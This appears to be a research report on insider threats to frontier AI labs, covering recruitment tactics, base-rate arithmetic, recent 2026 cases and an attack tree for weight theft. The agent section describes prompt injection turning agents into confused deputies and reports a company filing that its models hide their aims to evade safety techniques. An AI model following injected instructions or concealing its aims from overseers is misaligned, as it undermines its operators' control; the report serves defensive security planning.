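
RAND warns that a recruiter can hide who they work for and tailor their story to the employee's convictions. Intelligence officers call this a false flag. An employee who would never help a hostile government may help someone who seems to represent a friendly one, or a cause the employee believes in. Such an employee knows that the act breaks the rules but doesn't know who benefits.

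Kuo worked in this way, first describing the contact to Fondren as an academic friend in Hong Kong and later saying that the papers were going to officials in Taiwan. The contact actually worked for the Chinese government. Herbig doubts that Fondren believed the Taiwan story, since he had met the contact. But even a story that an employee only half believes can give them an excuse to continue.

Kuo told each man a different story, suited to that man's plans. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, was thinking of leaving the government for a well-paid consulting job. Kuo claimed to be setting up a defence consulting firm in Taiwan that would need partners like Bergersen.

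FBI stings are further evidence that people who sell secrets can't reliably tell who the buyer is. Brian Orr, a former computer engineer at an Air Force laboratory, sold data about the network that controls military satellites to an undercover FBI agent who he thought represented China. Chinese agents can presumably disguise who they work for in the same way.

A lab therefore can't assume that an employee who loves their country or believes in the company's mission would turn down every recruiter. Strong convictions may lead an employee to refuse some buyers but make them more receptive to a recruiter who claims to represent a different one.

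### People who join with a purpose

Planted insiders are the hardest group to count. Herbig's tables group spies by who recruited them, not by whether they took a job in order to spy. Guidance from CPNI (2021), the British government agency that later became NPSA, does separate insiders into people who join an organization in order to harm it, existing staff whom a third party coerces or recruits, staff who act on their own initiative, and former staff who act after leaving.

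NPSA's *Understanding insider threats* (2015) uses the agency's Insider Data Collection Study to warn employers about staff who joined without malicious intent but whose loyalties changed later. No hiring check can detect an intention that doesn't exist yet. In the American data, half of those who began spying since 1990 were 40 or older at the time. This is consistent with the warning, but it is only a hint because age isn't the same as years in the job.

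Employees can be hard to classify as either planted or recruited. Fondren was already writing papers for Kuo's contact when he took a government job in 2001 and regained a Top Secret clearance. Herbig doesn't suggest that China sent him to get the job, but it gave China a source inside the government whom it had already cultivated. Edward Buchanan, an Air Force trainee, offered secrets to East Germany and the Soviet Union in 1985 before he had any, planning to start spying as soon as his clearance came through.

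These records probably undercount planted insiders more than they do volunteers. A service that plants someone can choose a person with a clean history and train them not to attract attention. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence of how many planted insiders there are.

### The critical path

Motives alone don't explain why one resentful employee steals secrets and thousands of others don't. The best-known attempt to explain this is the critical-path model. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, apply it to hostile acts of many kinds, including spying, sabotage and deadly attacks on colleagues. CREST's *Implications of the critical pathway to insider risk for current personnel security* sets out its parts:

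1. The person has predispositions, such as personality or psychiatric problems, earlier rule-breaking or risky social contacts.
2. Stress adds to the risk.
3. The person starts to behave in ways that worry others.
4. The organization responds badly, or not at all.
5. The person prepares and carries out the act.

The order isn't strict, because stress or a poor response from management can come at several points. Other factors can also lead a person to leave the path. An article on the CIA's website, also called *Psychology of Espionage*, gives a shorter list of conditions: personality problems, a crisis and an easy opportunity. It adds that strengths in any of these areas reduce the risk.

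Jeffrey Charlton, an engineer at Lockheed, fits parts of the model. He retired early in 1989, unhappy with the terms, and took classified documents about Navy programmes with him. He later offered to sell them to undercover FBI agents for $100,000. Unlike MICE, the model draws attention to what the employer could have done differently. NPSA's list of risks also covers both the employee (personal problems and declining work) and the company (poor management and ineffective grievance procedures).

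The main objection to the model is that it comes from studying people who had already been caught. Investigators often find a divorce, a debt or a quarrel with a manager in an offender's past, but many employees who never commit a crime have had the same experiences. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company of 3,000 has three recruited employees, and that all three went through a personal crisis in the past year, as did 20% of the others. About 602 people have then had a crisis, three of whom have been recruited. Knowing that someone had a crisis raises the chance that they have been recruited from 0.1% to 0.5%, a fivefold increase, but 99.5% of the people who had a crisis have not been recruited.

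Offenders who escape detection may also differ from those who are caught. A spy who stays calm and gets on well with colleagues worries them less, and is less likely to end up in a study. Analysts accept the model partly because it matches their experience in the field, but that experience also comes from cases where the offender was caught. A fairer test would follow employees with similar backgrounds and stress, and compare those who later did harm with those who didn't, but the study would have to be very large because so few people do harm.

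The model can still be useful. Its claims that harm often develops over time and that employers can make things better or worse don't depend on whether it can identify spies. But a lab shouldn't use it to calculate the risk from a particular person.

### Why organizations miss warning signs

Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) collects mistakes from nuclear sites and other high-security organizations. They report that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. The remaining cases involved bulk material taken without anyone noticing, and Bunn and Sagan see every reason to think that insiders were responsible for those as well.

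That finding shows that strong defences against outsiders leave staff as the main remaining route for theft. It is about thefts rather than employees, so it doesn't mean that a large share of nuclear workers are dangerous. The unnoticed thefts are especially relevant to model weights, since copying a file leaves nothing missing.

Organizations make these mistakes partly because they don't hear about similar mistakes elsewhere. Bunn and Sagan point out that nuclear plants routinely share reports of safety incidents through international bodies, but that nothing comparable existed for security incidents. A manager who has never heard of an insider theft at a similar site has little reason to think that a strange request or an unlocked cabinet matters.

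Another reason is trust. Diamond mines and casinos expect their own workers to steal and plan for it. Staff at an organization with high morale and a strong sense of purpose may find the idea insulting, and may look for an innocent explanation when they notice something odd. This habit is hard to break because the innocent explanation is usually right.

Warning signs are also spread among different people. NPSA says that line managers are often the first to notice unusual behaviour, but a manager may know only that an employee's performance has dropped, while a friend knows about the employee's debts and the security team sees the downloads. Each sign is too weak to justify action on its own.

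Some insiders give few warning signs. The Software Engineering Institute recorded disgruntlement in only 51 of the roughly 1,100 insiders it studied, and 34 of those 51 had committed sabotage. Court records may omit much of the resentment, but a company that watched only its angriest staff would still have missed most of the people who stole or committed fraud.

### Three people among 3,000

Better detection might seem to be the answer, but recruited employees are so rare that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that a lab has 3,000 staff and an outsider has recruited three of them. The lab has a program that flags 90% of recruited employees and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. (All these figures are invented, and no published detector is known to be this good.)

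The program flags 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 recruited employees on average, along with 0.02 × 2,997 ≈ 60 innocent ones. The chance that a flagged employee is recruited is therefore 2.7 ÷ (2.7 + 60), or about 4%. This chance depends on how common recruited employees are as well as on how accurate the program is, which is known as the base-rate problem.

| Version of the program (all figures invented) | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
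|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 2.7 | 59.9 | 4% |
| Catches everyone, wrongly flags 2% | 3.0 | 59.9 | 5% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 2.7 | 3.0 | 47% |
| Two independent checks, each catching 90% and wrongly flagging 2% | 2.4 | 1.2 | 67% |

Reducing false accusations helps much more than catching more of the recruited employees, which barely helps. A second check works well in the table because it is independent of the first. In practice, the same behavior, such as an engineer working at night before a deadline, might trigger both checks, and the second would then clear far fewer innocent people.

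Running the program more often would flag more innocent staff. If it ran every month and its errors were independent from one month to the next, it would wrongly flag about 22% of innocent staff, or some 645 people, at least once a year. The lab also could not tell from the number of flags whether it had a problem. With no recruited employees, the program would produce about 60 flags instead of 63, and chance alone moves the total by more than that.

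The real base rate of recruited employees at any lab is unknown. The cases in the PERSEREC study average about three a year for the whole United States, but they include only known cases, and a frontier lab is a more attractive target than most employers. If the lab had 30 recruited employees instead of three, about 31% of the flags would be correct.

Checking a smaller group partly solves this problem. If the lab runs the program only on the 100 people who can reach the weights, it gets about two false flags instead of 60, which is few enough to investigate properly. The share of correct flags rises only if outsiders concentrate on that group. It would be about 58% if all three recruited employees were among the 100, but still 4% if outsiders recruited people at random. Outsiders who want the weights have good reason to target people who can reach them, but the group must include people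 with indirect access. Herbig found that 44% of those who began spying since 1990 held no current security clearance, and that some of them got information through accomplices, theft or documents kept from earlier work.

A cap on outgoing data applies to all 3,000 employees, so the lab doesn't need to know which three have been recruited.

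## How do frontier-lab staff differ from corporate staff, and who has been targeted?

Most of the evidence on deceived and recruited employees comes from hospitals, universities, government agencies and ordinary companies. How well it applies to an AI lab depends on whether the lab's staff differ from other employees in ways that matter to a thief. The few public cases at AI and neighbouring technology companies are a place to start, though only one has produced a conviction.

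| Case | Status | What the person or group wanted | Type of insider | Were weights at stake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–2023 | Conviction for stealing trade secrets, under appeal | Designs for AI chips and supercomputers | Employee with business plans of his own | No |
| OpenAI, 2024 | The company's own report | Control of employees' computers | Attempt to deceive employees | Unknown |
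| OpenAI, 2026 | Criminal charge, no verdict | Confidential conversations | Employee; it is unclear whether anyone was behind him | Not directly |
| Palantir, 2026 | Indictment, no verdict | Information about staff, and a chance to harass them | None; an outsider followed employees | No sign of it |
| Anthropic, up to 2026 | The company's statement to investors | Jobs under false names | Possible planted insiders | Unknown |

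### A conviction at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents from the company's network to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During those months he discussed a senior job with a young Chinese technology company and then began founding his own. He told investors he could adapt Google's designs to make an AI supercomputer. He downloaded the documents to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

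The documents described Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine, and a network card that links them. These secrets would help a company train and run large models, but they didn't include any model's weights.

In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out those counts in August for lack of that proof but upheld the theft counts. According to the ruling, quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the trial evidence showed thefts that were "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

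Ding was sentenced to a year less one day in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He is appealing. The US State Department has also sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

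The August ruling affects how a defender should classify the case. After the verdict, an FBI official said that Ding had stolen the secrets on behalf of China's government, but the finding left standing by the ruling is that an employee stole documents while planning a business. Nobody proved that an outsider had asked for them. Ding was therefore neither deceived nor planted, and "recruited" fits only loosely, because another company was courting him. His lawyers disputed even the business motive. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports their argument that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. An attack tree in which every route begins with an outsider's approach would omit his case.

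The case is better evidence about the theft of ideas than about the theft of weights, because weights involve far more data. Two thousand pages in 11 months is about six pages a day. If each page takes up one megabyte and a model's weights take up two terabytes (both figures are invented), Ding would have moved about 6 megabytes a day, while someone copying the weights over the same period would have to move about 6 gigabytes a day, a thousand times as much. A disorganized thief may go unnoticed moving a few megabytes a day but still have little chance of going unnoticed moving gigabytes.

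### A recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. He is presumed innocent, and his defence has asked the public to withhold judgment, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026).

On about 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder that had been placed in an executive conference room roughly two days earlier. Its contents were encrypted. According to the complaint, as summarized in the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), cameras had recorded the engineer near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to enter it or attend meetings there. Those meetings often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government.

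Prosecutors also allege, according to Bot Mutiny, that a bag holding the engineer's identity card contained a second, similar device, and that he made a series of queries to a productivity tool about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. Gioino's *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (2026) reports that, according to the FBI, he used the chatbot to work out how to plant the recorder and the family had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia, his home country. OpenAI has dismissed him, according to the Associated Press' *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

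Even if all of this is true, it doesn't show whether he was planted at OpenAI, recruited later, or acting alone. He had worked there since July 2025, about 14 months before the discovery. The charge concerns the interception of speech, so prosecutors can win without proving that he acted for anyone else. The director of national intelligence spoke of "foreign threats" when the Justice Department announced the arrest, but that remark is not evidence. Officials also spoke confidently about China's role in Ding's thefts, and the judge later found that role unproved.

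An audio recorder could capture spoken research ideas, and perhaps details that would help somebody plan a later theft, but it can't copy terabytes of weights. A map of permissions would miss the alleged route, because it would show the engineer as having no access to the room. A socio-technical model could find the route only if it included the door and the ways a person might get past it without permission.

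### Approaches from outside

OpenAI reported in October 2024 that a group it suspected of being based in China had sent spear-phishing emails to employees' work and personal addresses. The emails carried malware that could have given the group control of an employee's computer. OpenAI said the attempt failed. Such control has many uses, so it is unclear from the attempt whether the group wanted weights, research or something else.

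Anthropic said in its 2026 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it has been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expects this to continue. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the statement and adds that the filing also warns of state-backed groups and competitors putting pressure on staff after they are hired.

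The statement about false identities deserves more weight than the warning about pressure on staff. The warning is part of a list of things that might go wrong, which takes up about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's filing. Companies include such lists partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The statement about false identities describes something that has already happened, and a company preparing to sell shares would have little reason to invent it. But it leaves out how many people applied, whether any were hired and what they wanted, which may have been the weights or only a salary.

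Prosecutors say that a Russian man, an outsider, spied for Moscow on employees of Palantir, an American software and defence company. *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) describes allegations that he compiled dossiers on employees and their families, photographed laptop screens at cafés near the Palo Alto offices and followed one woman for nearly 30 miles until she found a police car. According to the FBI, the Russian government recruited him through the messaging service Telegram, directed him and paid him. *Russian National Indicted in Alleged Spy Operation Targeting Palo Alto Tech Workers* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he has been in custody since his first court appearance on 2 November.

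Prosecutors say the motive was Palantir's help to Ukraine and the aim was to target and harass staff, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Indicts Russian National for Stalking Palantir Employees as ‘Foreign Agent’* (2026). The case matters to AI labs because a dossier on an employee's family would be just as useful for deceiving or threatening that employee. Constantin names this case, the OpenAI recorder and an affair at the chip company Nvidia as the events that have put state espionage on Silicon Valley's agenda.

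### Has anyone stolen weights through a lab's staff?

No publicly known case shows that anyone has stolen model weights through lab staff. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of weights by any route, and none of the 2026 cases above includes an allegation of weight theft.

The closest case is a leak from the French developer Mistral. In January 2024 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic" employee of a customer with early access had leaked an older model. An attack tree that covered only the lab's own staff would have missed this route. Employees of any other organization that holds a copy of the weights, such as a customer or a cloud provider, could also leak them.

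A record of no known thefts is evidence only against high rates of theft. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten labs have each held valuable weights for three years, and that each lab has a 9.5% chance of a theft every year. The chance of no thefts in those 30 lab-years is 0.905³⁰, or about 5%. Statisticians often treat results less likely than 5% as hard to explain by luck, so the record counts against yearly rates above about 9.5%, but not against lower ones. If the public learns of only one theft in four, the same record is compatible with a rate four times as high, or 38% a year.

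### Eight proposed differences

People who write about lab security often suggest that lab staff are unusual. For each trait, the table separates the claim that lab staff have it from the claim that it makes the theft of weights through staff more likely.

| Proposed difference | Lab staff have it | It makes theft of weights more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Broad access to weights | Plausible | Plausible |
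| Publishing and open discussion | Documented | Only asserted |
| Strong convictions about AI | Documented | Only asserted |
| Rapid hiring and poaching | Documented | Plausible |
| Wealth | Plausible | Only asserted |
| Relatives within reach of foreign states | Plausible | Plausible |
| Dense social ties across companies | Only asserted | Plausible |
| AI agents with employees' permissions | Documented | Plausible |

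Nothing in the last column is documented, because there are no known thefts to study. "Documented" in the middle column means there is evidence of the trait at one or more labs. Hardly anyone has measured the same trait at banks or chip companies, so these entries don't by themselves show that lab staff differ from corporate staff.

### Access, talk and convictions

Broad access would matter most, since each extra person who can copy the weights adds another way to steal them. Labs generally don't publish how many people can. The number could be large because many kinds of work depend on the models, from training and testing them to running them for customers, but people can use a model without being able to read its files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast weights, which a lab can keep on a few secured servers, with research ideas, which engineers, operations staff and IT workers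 often need for their jobs. A lab may be unable to avoid broad access to ideas, but it can largely decide how many people have access to the weights through how it sets up its servers.

*Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, an investor newsletter from Weiss Ratings, reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two new models. The order suggests that some foreign employees had been using the models, but it isn't evidence of who could have copied the weights.

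Access also varies widely within a company. At Meta, the staff of the Superintelligence Lab work in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, according to a Financial Times report that Constantin summarizes. An accountant at a lab may have no more to do with model weights than an accountant at a bank. Access probably differs more between that accountant and an engineer on the training team than between the average lab employee and the average office worker.

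The habit of open discussion is easier to document. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind most large language models, and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use both as examples of highly valuable ideas. They also regard casual conversations, conference talks and social events as major risks that technical controls alone can't address.

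The researchers consulted 20 experts, who rated threats from human intelligence, meaning the use of people to obtain secrets, as highly feasible for every class of attacker from OC1 to OC5. Each expert marked each attack technique as feasible or not, and the researchers combined the answers into a five-point scale. A high score therefore shows that many experts thought a technique could work, not how often it would.

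This open discussion concerns ideas, and nobody can give away model weights in a conference talk. It may help a thief indirectly, since papers and talks reveal who works on what. But the same is true of chip designers who publish papers and bankers who list their jobs online.

Social ties across companies are the least well supported of the eight. The main evidence is the workshop remark, reported by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, about ideas leaking at parties. Nobody seems to have counted how many friends lab staff have at rival labs, or compared the number with that for other engineers in the same city. The ties would matter if they exist, because friends or relatives recruited 17% of the Americans in Herbig's data who began spying since 1990. Employees might also be less likely to report a request from a friend than one from a stranger.

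Strong convictions among staff are well documented, at least at Anthropic. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's employees have spoken publicly about the dangers of powerful AI, and that its S-1 filing acknowledges concern inside the company about catastrophic or existential risk. These convictions also influence who joins. Semafor reports that most of Anthropic's quarrels with the White House have strengthened its safety-first reputation among the engineers it is trying to hire.

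The link between conviction and theft is much weaker. An employee who believes that AI should be open to everyone has a reason to leak weights, and one who thinks a rival would be more responsible might be persuaded to help it. But an employee who fears that AI could kill everyone has a strong reason not to hand a dangerous model to a stranger. Which effect is larger probably depends on the person. The public cases provide little evidence because Ding's plans were commercial, the OpenAI engineer's alleged motive is unknown, and "over-enthusiastic" is only Mensch's description of someone else's employee. Still, a false-flag recruiter needs an employee with a cause, and labs have many such employees.

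### Hiring, money and family

Labs compete hard for engineers and hire fast, which gives an outsider more chances to plant someone. Suppose, with invented figures, that one new employee in 2,000 is a planted insider. A lab that hires 1,000 people in a year then has about a 39% chance of taking on at least one, while a company that hires 50 has about a 2.5% chance. This calculation uses the same rate per hire for both, but the lab's rate may be higher, because it is a more attractive target and its managers may be in a hurry to fill posts, or lower if it checks applicants more carefully.

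Poaching makes it harder to notice when someone is recruiting an employee to steal. Lab engineers get messages about jobs from strangers, most of whom really are recruiters. The hackers who robbed Binance used a false job interview, and a Chinese start-up was courting Ding when his thefts began, though nothing suggests that it asked him for documents. A lab that told its staff to report every unexpected job offer would get many harmless reports, and some employees would rather not tell their employer that they are talking to a rival.

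Any company that doubles its staff in a year has the same problem, though AI labs may have it to a greater degree.

Frontier-lab staff are plausibly wealthier than corporate staff, at least if they own shares. Semafor described Anthropic's planned share sale as worth nearly $1 trillion, meaning the value of the whole company, and the shares were listed in November 2026. That valuation doesn't show how many employees have become rich, or how rich they are. Wealth could make theft either less or more likely. A wealthy employee is expensive to bribe, and one who owns shares would lose money if a theft damaged the company, but wealth also makes people worth threatening or extorting. A good salary also doesn't satisfy every ambition, as with Ding, who had a job at Google but wanted to run his own company.

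Relatives abroad are a more serious concern, because labs employ people from many countries and some governments put pressure on citizens' families. In its filing, Anthropic treats pressure on its staff as a possibility, but no public case at a lab shows that it has happened. Herbig's finding that coercion was rare offers little reassurance about employees with families abroad. If the allegations in the Palantir case are true, a state can also reach employees and their families inside the United States, including those with no foreign ties, and asking which employees have relatives abroad would miss that threat.

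We can conclude little from the nationalities of the accused, Ding (Chinese) and the OpenAI engineer (Saudi). Two people are too few to give a rate, and investigators who look for links to foreign governments will mostly find people who have them. Suppose that a lab of 3,000 has three recruited employees, as in the earlier invented example, and that all three are among 1,000 staff with relatives abroad. The other 997 people in that group have done nothing wrong, and a recruiter who knew that the lab watched only that group would look for someone outside it.

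### AI agents that act with an employee's permissions

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands and use other software to finish a task. The simplest way to give it the permissions it needs is to let it use those of the employee who started it. The lab's systems then treat the agent's actions as the employee's own.

Labs increasingly rely on agents. Anthropic says in its filing that its models write a large and growing share of its code and carry out more and more of its research, including safety research. The company warns investors that misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developers did not intend, could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems or let the models operate outside its controls. Nolan also reports that, according to the company, its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by hiding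 their aims.

For an outsider who works through staff, agents change each of the familiar routes a little:

- An outsider who takes over a deceived employee's account also gets the use of that employee's agents, which can search and copy much faster than a person.
- A recruited employee can have an agent do work that the employee lacks the skill for. The OpenAI complaint alleges something like this on a small scale, with a chatbot and a productivity tool.
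- A planted employee could get access through an agent that has broader permissions than the employee's job requires.

An outsider can also exploit an employee's access through an AI agent without any human mistake. Agents read emails, documents and web pages, and may follow instructions that outsiders have put in them, which researchers call prompt injection. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that can be tricked into misusing its authority. The log shows the account of the employee who started the agent, even though that employee was not deceived and did not agree to anything.

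In a map of permissions like Heat-ray's, the lab would therefore have to link the employee to the agent, the agent to every system it can use, and every source of text the agent reads to the agent. Links of the last kind can begin outside the company, and an ordinary map of logins wouldn't include them.

Agents also tend to make the same mistakes. Colleagues who share training and habits may fall for the same story, but two copies of one model are far more alike. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one malicious text in 100 fools a certain model, and that a lab uses one copy to request a file transfer and a second to approve it. If the copies failed independently, one text in 10,000 would get past both. If they responded identically to the same text, one in 100 would, and the second copy's approval would add no protection. The real rate would be somewhere in between, depending on what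 other input each copy had received.

The leaders and experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked frameworks for agents' permissions as the third most important priority in AI security. They also ranked the study of AI systems that attack the computers they run on among the ten most cost-effective priorities. The paper discloses that one author co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, although the ranking came from the people consulted.

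Other companies share this exposure. An internal AI tool was among the elements that preceded the Binance theft. Labs may differ because an agent that helps train a model may need to work directly with the weight files. A lab can check that access in the agent's recorded permissions, while an employee's debts and loyalties are mostly unrecorded.

### What lab staff share with everyone else

The known cases used ordinary methods. Ding copied documents to a personal cloud account, which an employee of almost any company could try. The 2024 emails to OpenAI's staff carried malicious software, as phishing emails to banks and hospitals do. False names on job applications and photographs of laptop screens in cafés aren't specific to AI either. Labs also use the same kinds of email, cloud storage and login systems as other companies, so they have the same weaknesses and can use the same remedies.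 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the measures in the first two of their five security levels for research ideas match common good practice in industry.

Technical skill doesn't seem to offer much protection. Working in IT didn't protect employees in the phishing experiment by Lain and colleagues, and nearly half of the unwarned researchers in the Twente telephone experiment gave in. Neither group worked at a frontier lab, but a lab would need evidence to assume its own staff are harder to fool.

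Cases in other industries closely resemble Ding's. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California describes an engineer who transferred more than 3,600 files from a Los Angeles-area research company. The stolen technology included ways to detect nuclear missile launches and help fighter planes avoid heat-seeking missiles. The engineer pleaded guilty to one count of stealing trade secrets and was sentenced to 46 months in prison, almost four times Ding's sentence. An Israeli citizen working in Arizona pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal semiconductor design data and was sentenced to time served, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*.

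We can't use the criminal sentences to rank the industries by danger, because they also depend on the charges, the plea and the judge. But the cases do show that employees take valuable technical files even in fields that have guarded secrets for much longer than AI labs have. Defence companies can also draw on government security clearances, which involve far more checking than most private employers do. Even so, 56% of the Americans in Herbig's data who began spying since 1990 held a current clearance. This doesn't show that clearances are useless, since cleared employees usually have access to more secrets, but it does show that people who have passed one can still become spies.

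Finance is the best comparison for ordinary insider attacks, since most of those in the banking study that Dimkov and colleagues cite needed no technical knowledge. If the same is true at labs, an engineer's programming skill matters less than which files the engineer can open on a normal working day.

Determining whether lab staff are more likely to be recruited than bank staff would require knowing how many people work in each kind of job, how many of them outsiders approached, and how many agreed. Nobody has those numbers for either group. A lab that needs a starting estimate has better reason to use the figures for other office workers, with a wide range around them, than to assume that people who build AI are unusually loyal or unusually easy to recruit.

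## What does an attack tree for weight theft through staff look like?

Nobody appears to have published an attack tree for the theft of model weights through a lab's staff. The closest work is a pair of RAND catalogues of attack vectors, which are single techniques that bring an attacker nearer to the target. The 2024 study lists 38 vectors for stealing weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 for stealing research ideas, under the same nine headings. Neither catalogue shows which techniques an attacker needs together and which are alternatives, so a lab can't use them to find a cut.

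Even a small attack tree, with one node for each broad kind of technique, shows which controls affect the most routes to the weights. Its gaps are also easier to spot than those of a large tree.

### Two catalogues of techniques

RAND took its 38 vectors mainly from published work and expert interviews. Most are on the list because there is evidence of a real attack that used them. RAND included a few without public evidence, either because most of the experts who commented thought the technique was new but likely, or because several experts testified to attacks that remain secret. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study, calls the vectors "meaningfully distinct" in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, although RAND acknowledges that some overlap.

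The experts also scored how feasible each vector is for each class of attacker, from amateurs (OC1) to top-priority state operations (OC5). A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%. The table gives RAND's scores for the vectors that most directly involve employees, suppliers or the company's leaders.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
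|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Physical access to devices in other locations, such as an employee's home | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extorting an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Planting an employee | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Leverage over the company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
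| Access approved by the company's leaders | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Routes through staff fall under several of RAND's categories: social engineering under compromised credentials, a stolen laptop under physical access, and bribery under human intelligence. A lab that read only the human intelligence category would miss social engineering, which has the highest score in the table for every attacker class up to OC4.

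An analyst who put these scores straight into an attack tree would get wrong answers. The scores are for an average technology company with only SL1 security, and a frontier lab should do better than that. They also can't be multiplied along a chain, because each score already includes the difficulty of the steps that have to come first. For an OC2 attacker, RAND gives social engineering a 60–80% chance and the expansion of illegitimate access, such as going from one account to a more powerful one, a 40–60% chance. Multiplying them gives 24–48%, but the second figure already includes the difficulty of getting in, so the product counts it twice and makes the chain look harder than the experts thought it was.

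The OC3 column may also overstate what any single attacker can do, because each score is for whichever attacker in the class is best at that technique. The class includes both criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, who may be good at different techniques.

The experts had fairly similar views on digital attacks, but their views varied widely on human intelligence, physical access and suppliers, which matter most here. They also agreed less about state attackers than about weaker ones. Most commented on fewer than half of the vectors. RAND therefore describes each score as a rough centre of opinion rather than a calculated average.

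Ten experts attended a workshop for the 2026 catalogue in May 2025, and ten more contributed separately. Workshop participants consistently named human intelligence as the highest-priority threat. The catalogue includes six vectors specific to ideas, among them elicitation, in which someone draws out information through apparently innocent conversation, and former employees, who take what they know with them.

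The two studies seem to conflict on weak attackers. In 2024 the experts gave amateurs at most a 20% chance of succeeding through bribery or extortion, while the 2026 participants rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker. This is probably partly because the targets differed, since an amateur might learn a research idea by chatting to an engineer but can't get terabytes of weights that way. The methods also differed, as the 2026 participants gave only yes-or-no answers. The 2026 report doesn't include the scores for each vector, and the appendix it cites for them is about something else, so it's hard to explain the conflict further, but the 2024 scores are the better guide for weights.

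Both studies warn that their lists are incomplete. RAND assumes that there are vectors security experts don't yet know about, and it excludes from its scope "the ability to creatively string these attack vectors together". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a real campaign will typically chain several vectors. They also say that 38 of their 44 vectors come from RAND's study, but only about 30 have similar names in both lists. Seduction is only in the later list, for example, as are leaks through AI coding assistants, and access approved by the company's leaders is only in RAND's.

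### A tree with six basic steps

Suppose that an outsider tries to get a copy of a lab's weights through its staff. The root of the tree is an AND node, because three things all have to be true:

- A: the outsider gains an employee's authority.
- B: one person's authority is enough to read the weights.
- C: the copy leaves the lab without anyone noticing in time to stop it.

A is an OR node with four branches: a deceived insider, a recruited insider, a planted insider, and a compromised device, which is an employee's computer that the outsider controls.

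| Basic step (all figures invented) | Chance |
|---|---|
| A: deceived login | 30% |
| A: compromised device | 15% |
| A: recruited insider | 5% |
| A: planted insider | 2% |
| B: one person's authority is enough | 50% |
| C: the copy leaves unnoticed | 40% |

B is a condition rather than an action, and it depends largely on how the lab organizes access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine an AI company with good ordinary security but no divisions between teams. An attacker who takes over one account there can read every team's research. If teams share only what others need, the same account exposes little beyond one team's work.

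C has no close match in the 2024 catalogue. Some vectors, such as those for communicating with isolated networks, can help to get data out, but none is simply the transfer of a very large file. A lab that built its tree only from the catalogue could leave out this step, which every thief of weights has to complete.

If the steps are independent and the outsider tries every branch of A, the chance that at least one branch works is 1 − 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.98, or 44.6%. The chance of stealing the weights is then 0.446 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 8.9%. The next table compares three controls, each applied alone.

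| Control (all figures invented) | What changes | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 8.9% |
| Phishing-resistant logins | Deceived login falls from 30% to 3% | 4.6% |
| Two-person authorization | B falls from 50% to 5% | 0.9% |
| Limit on outgoing data | C falls from 40% to 10% | 2.2% |

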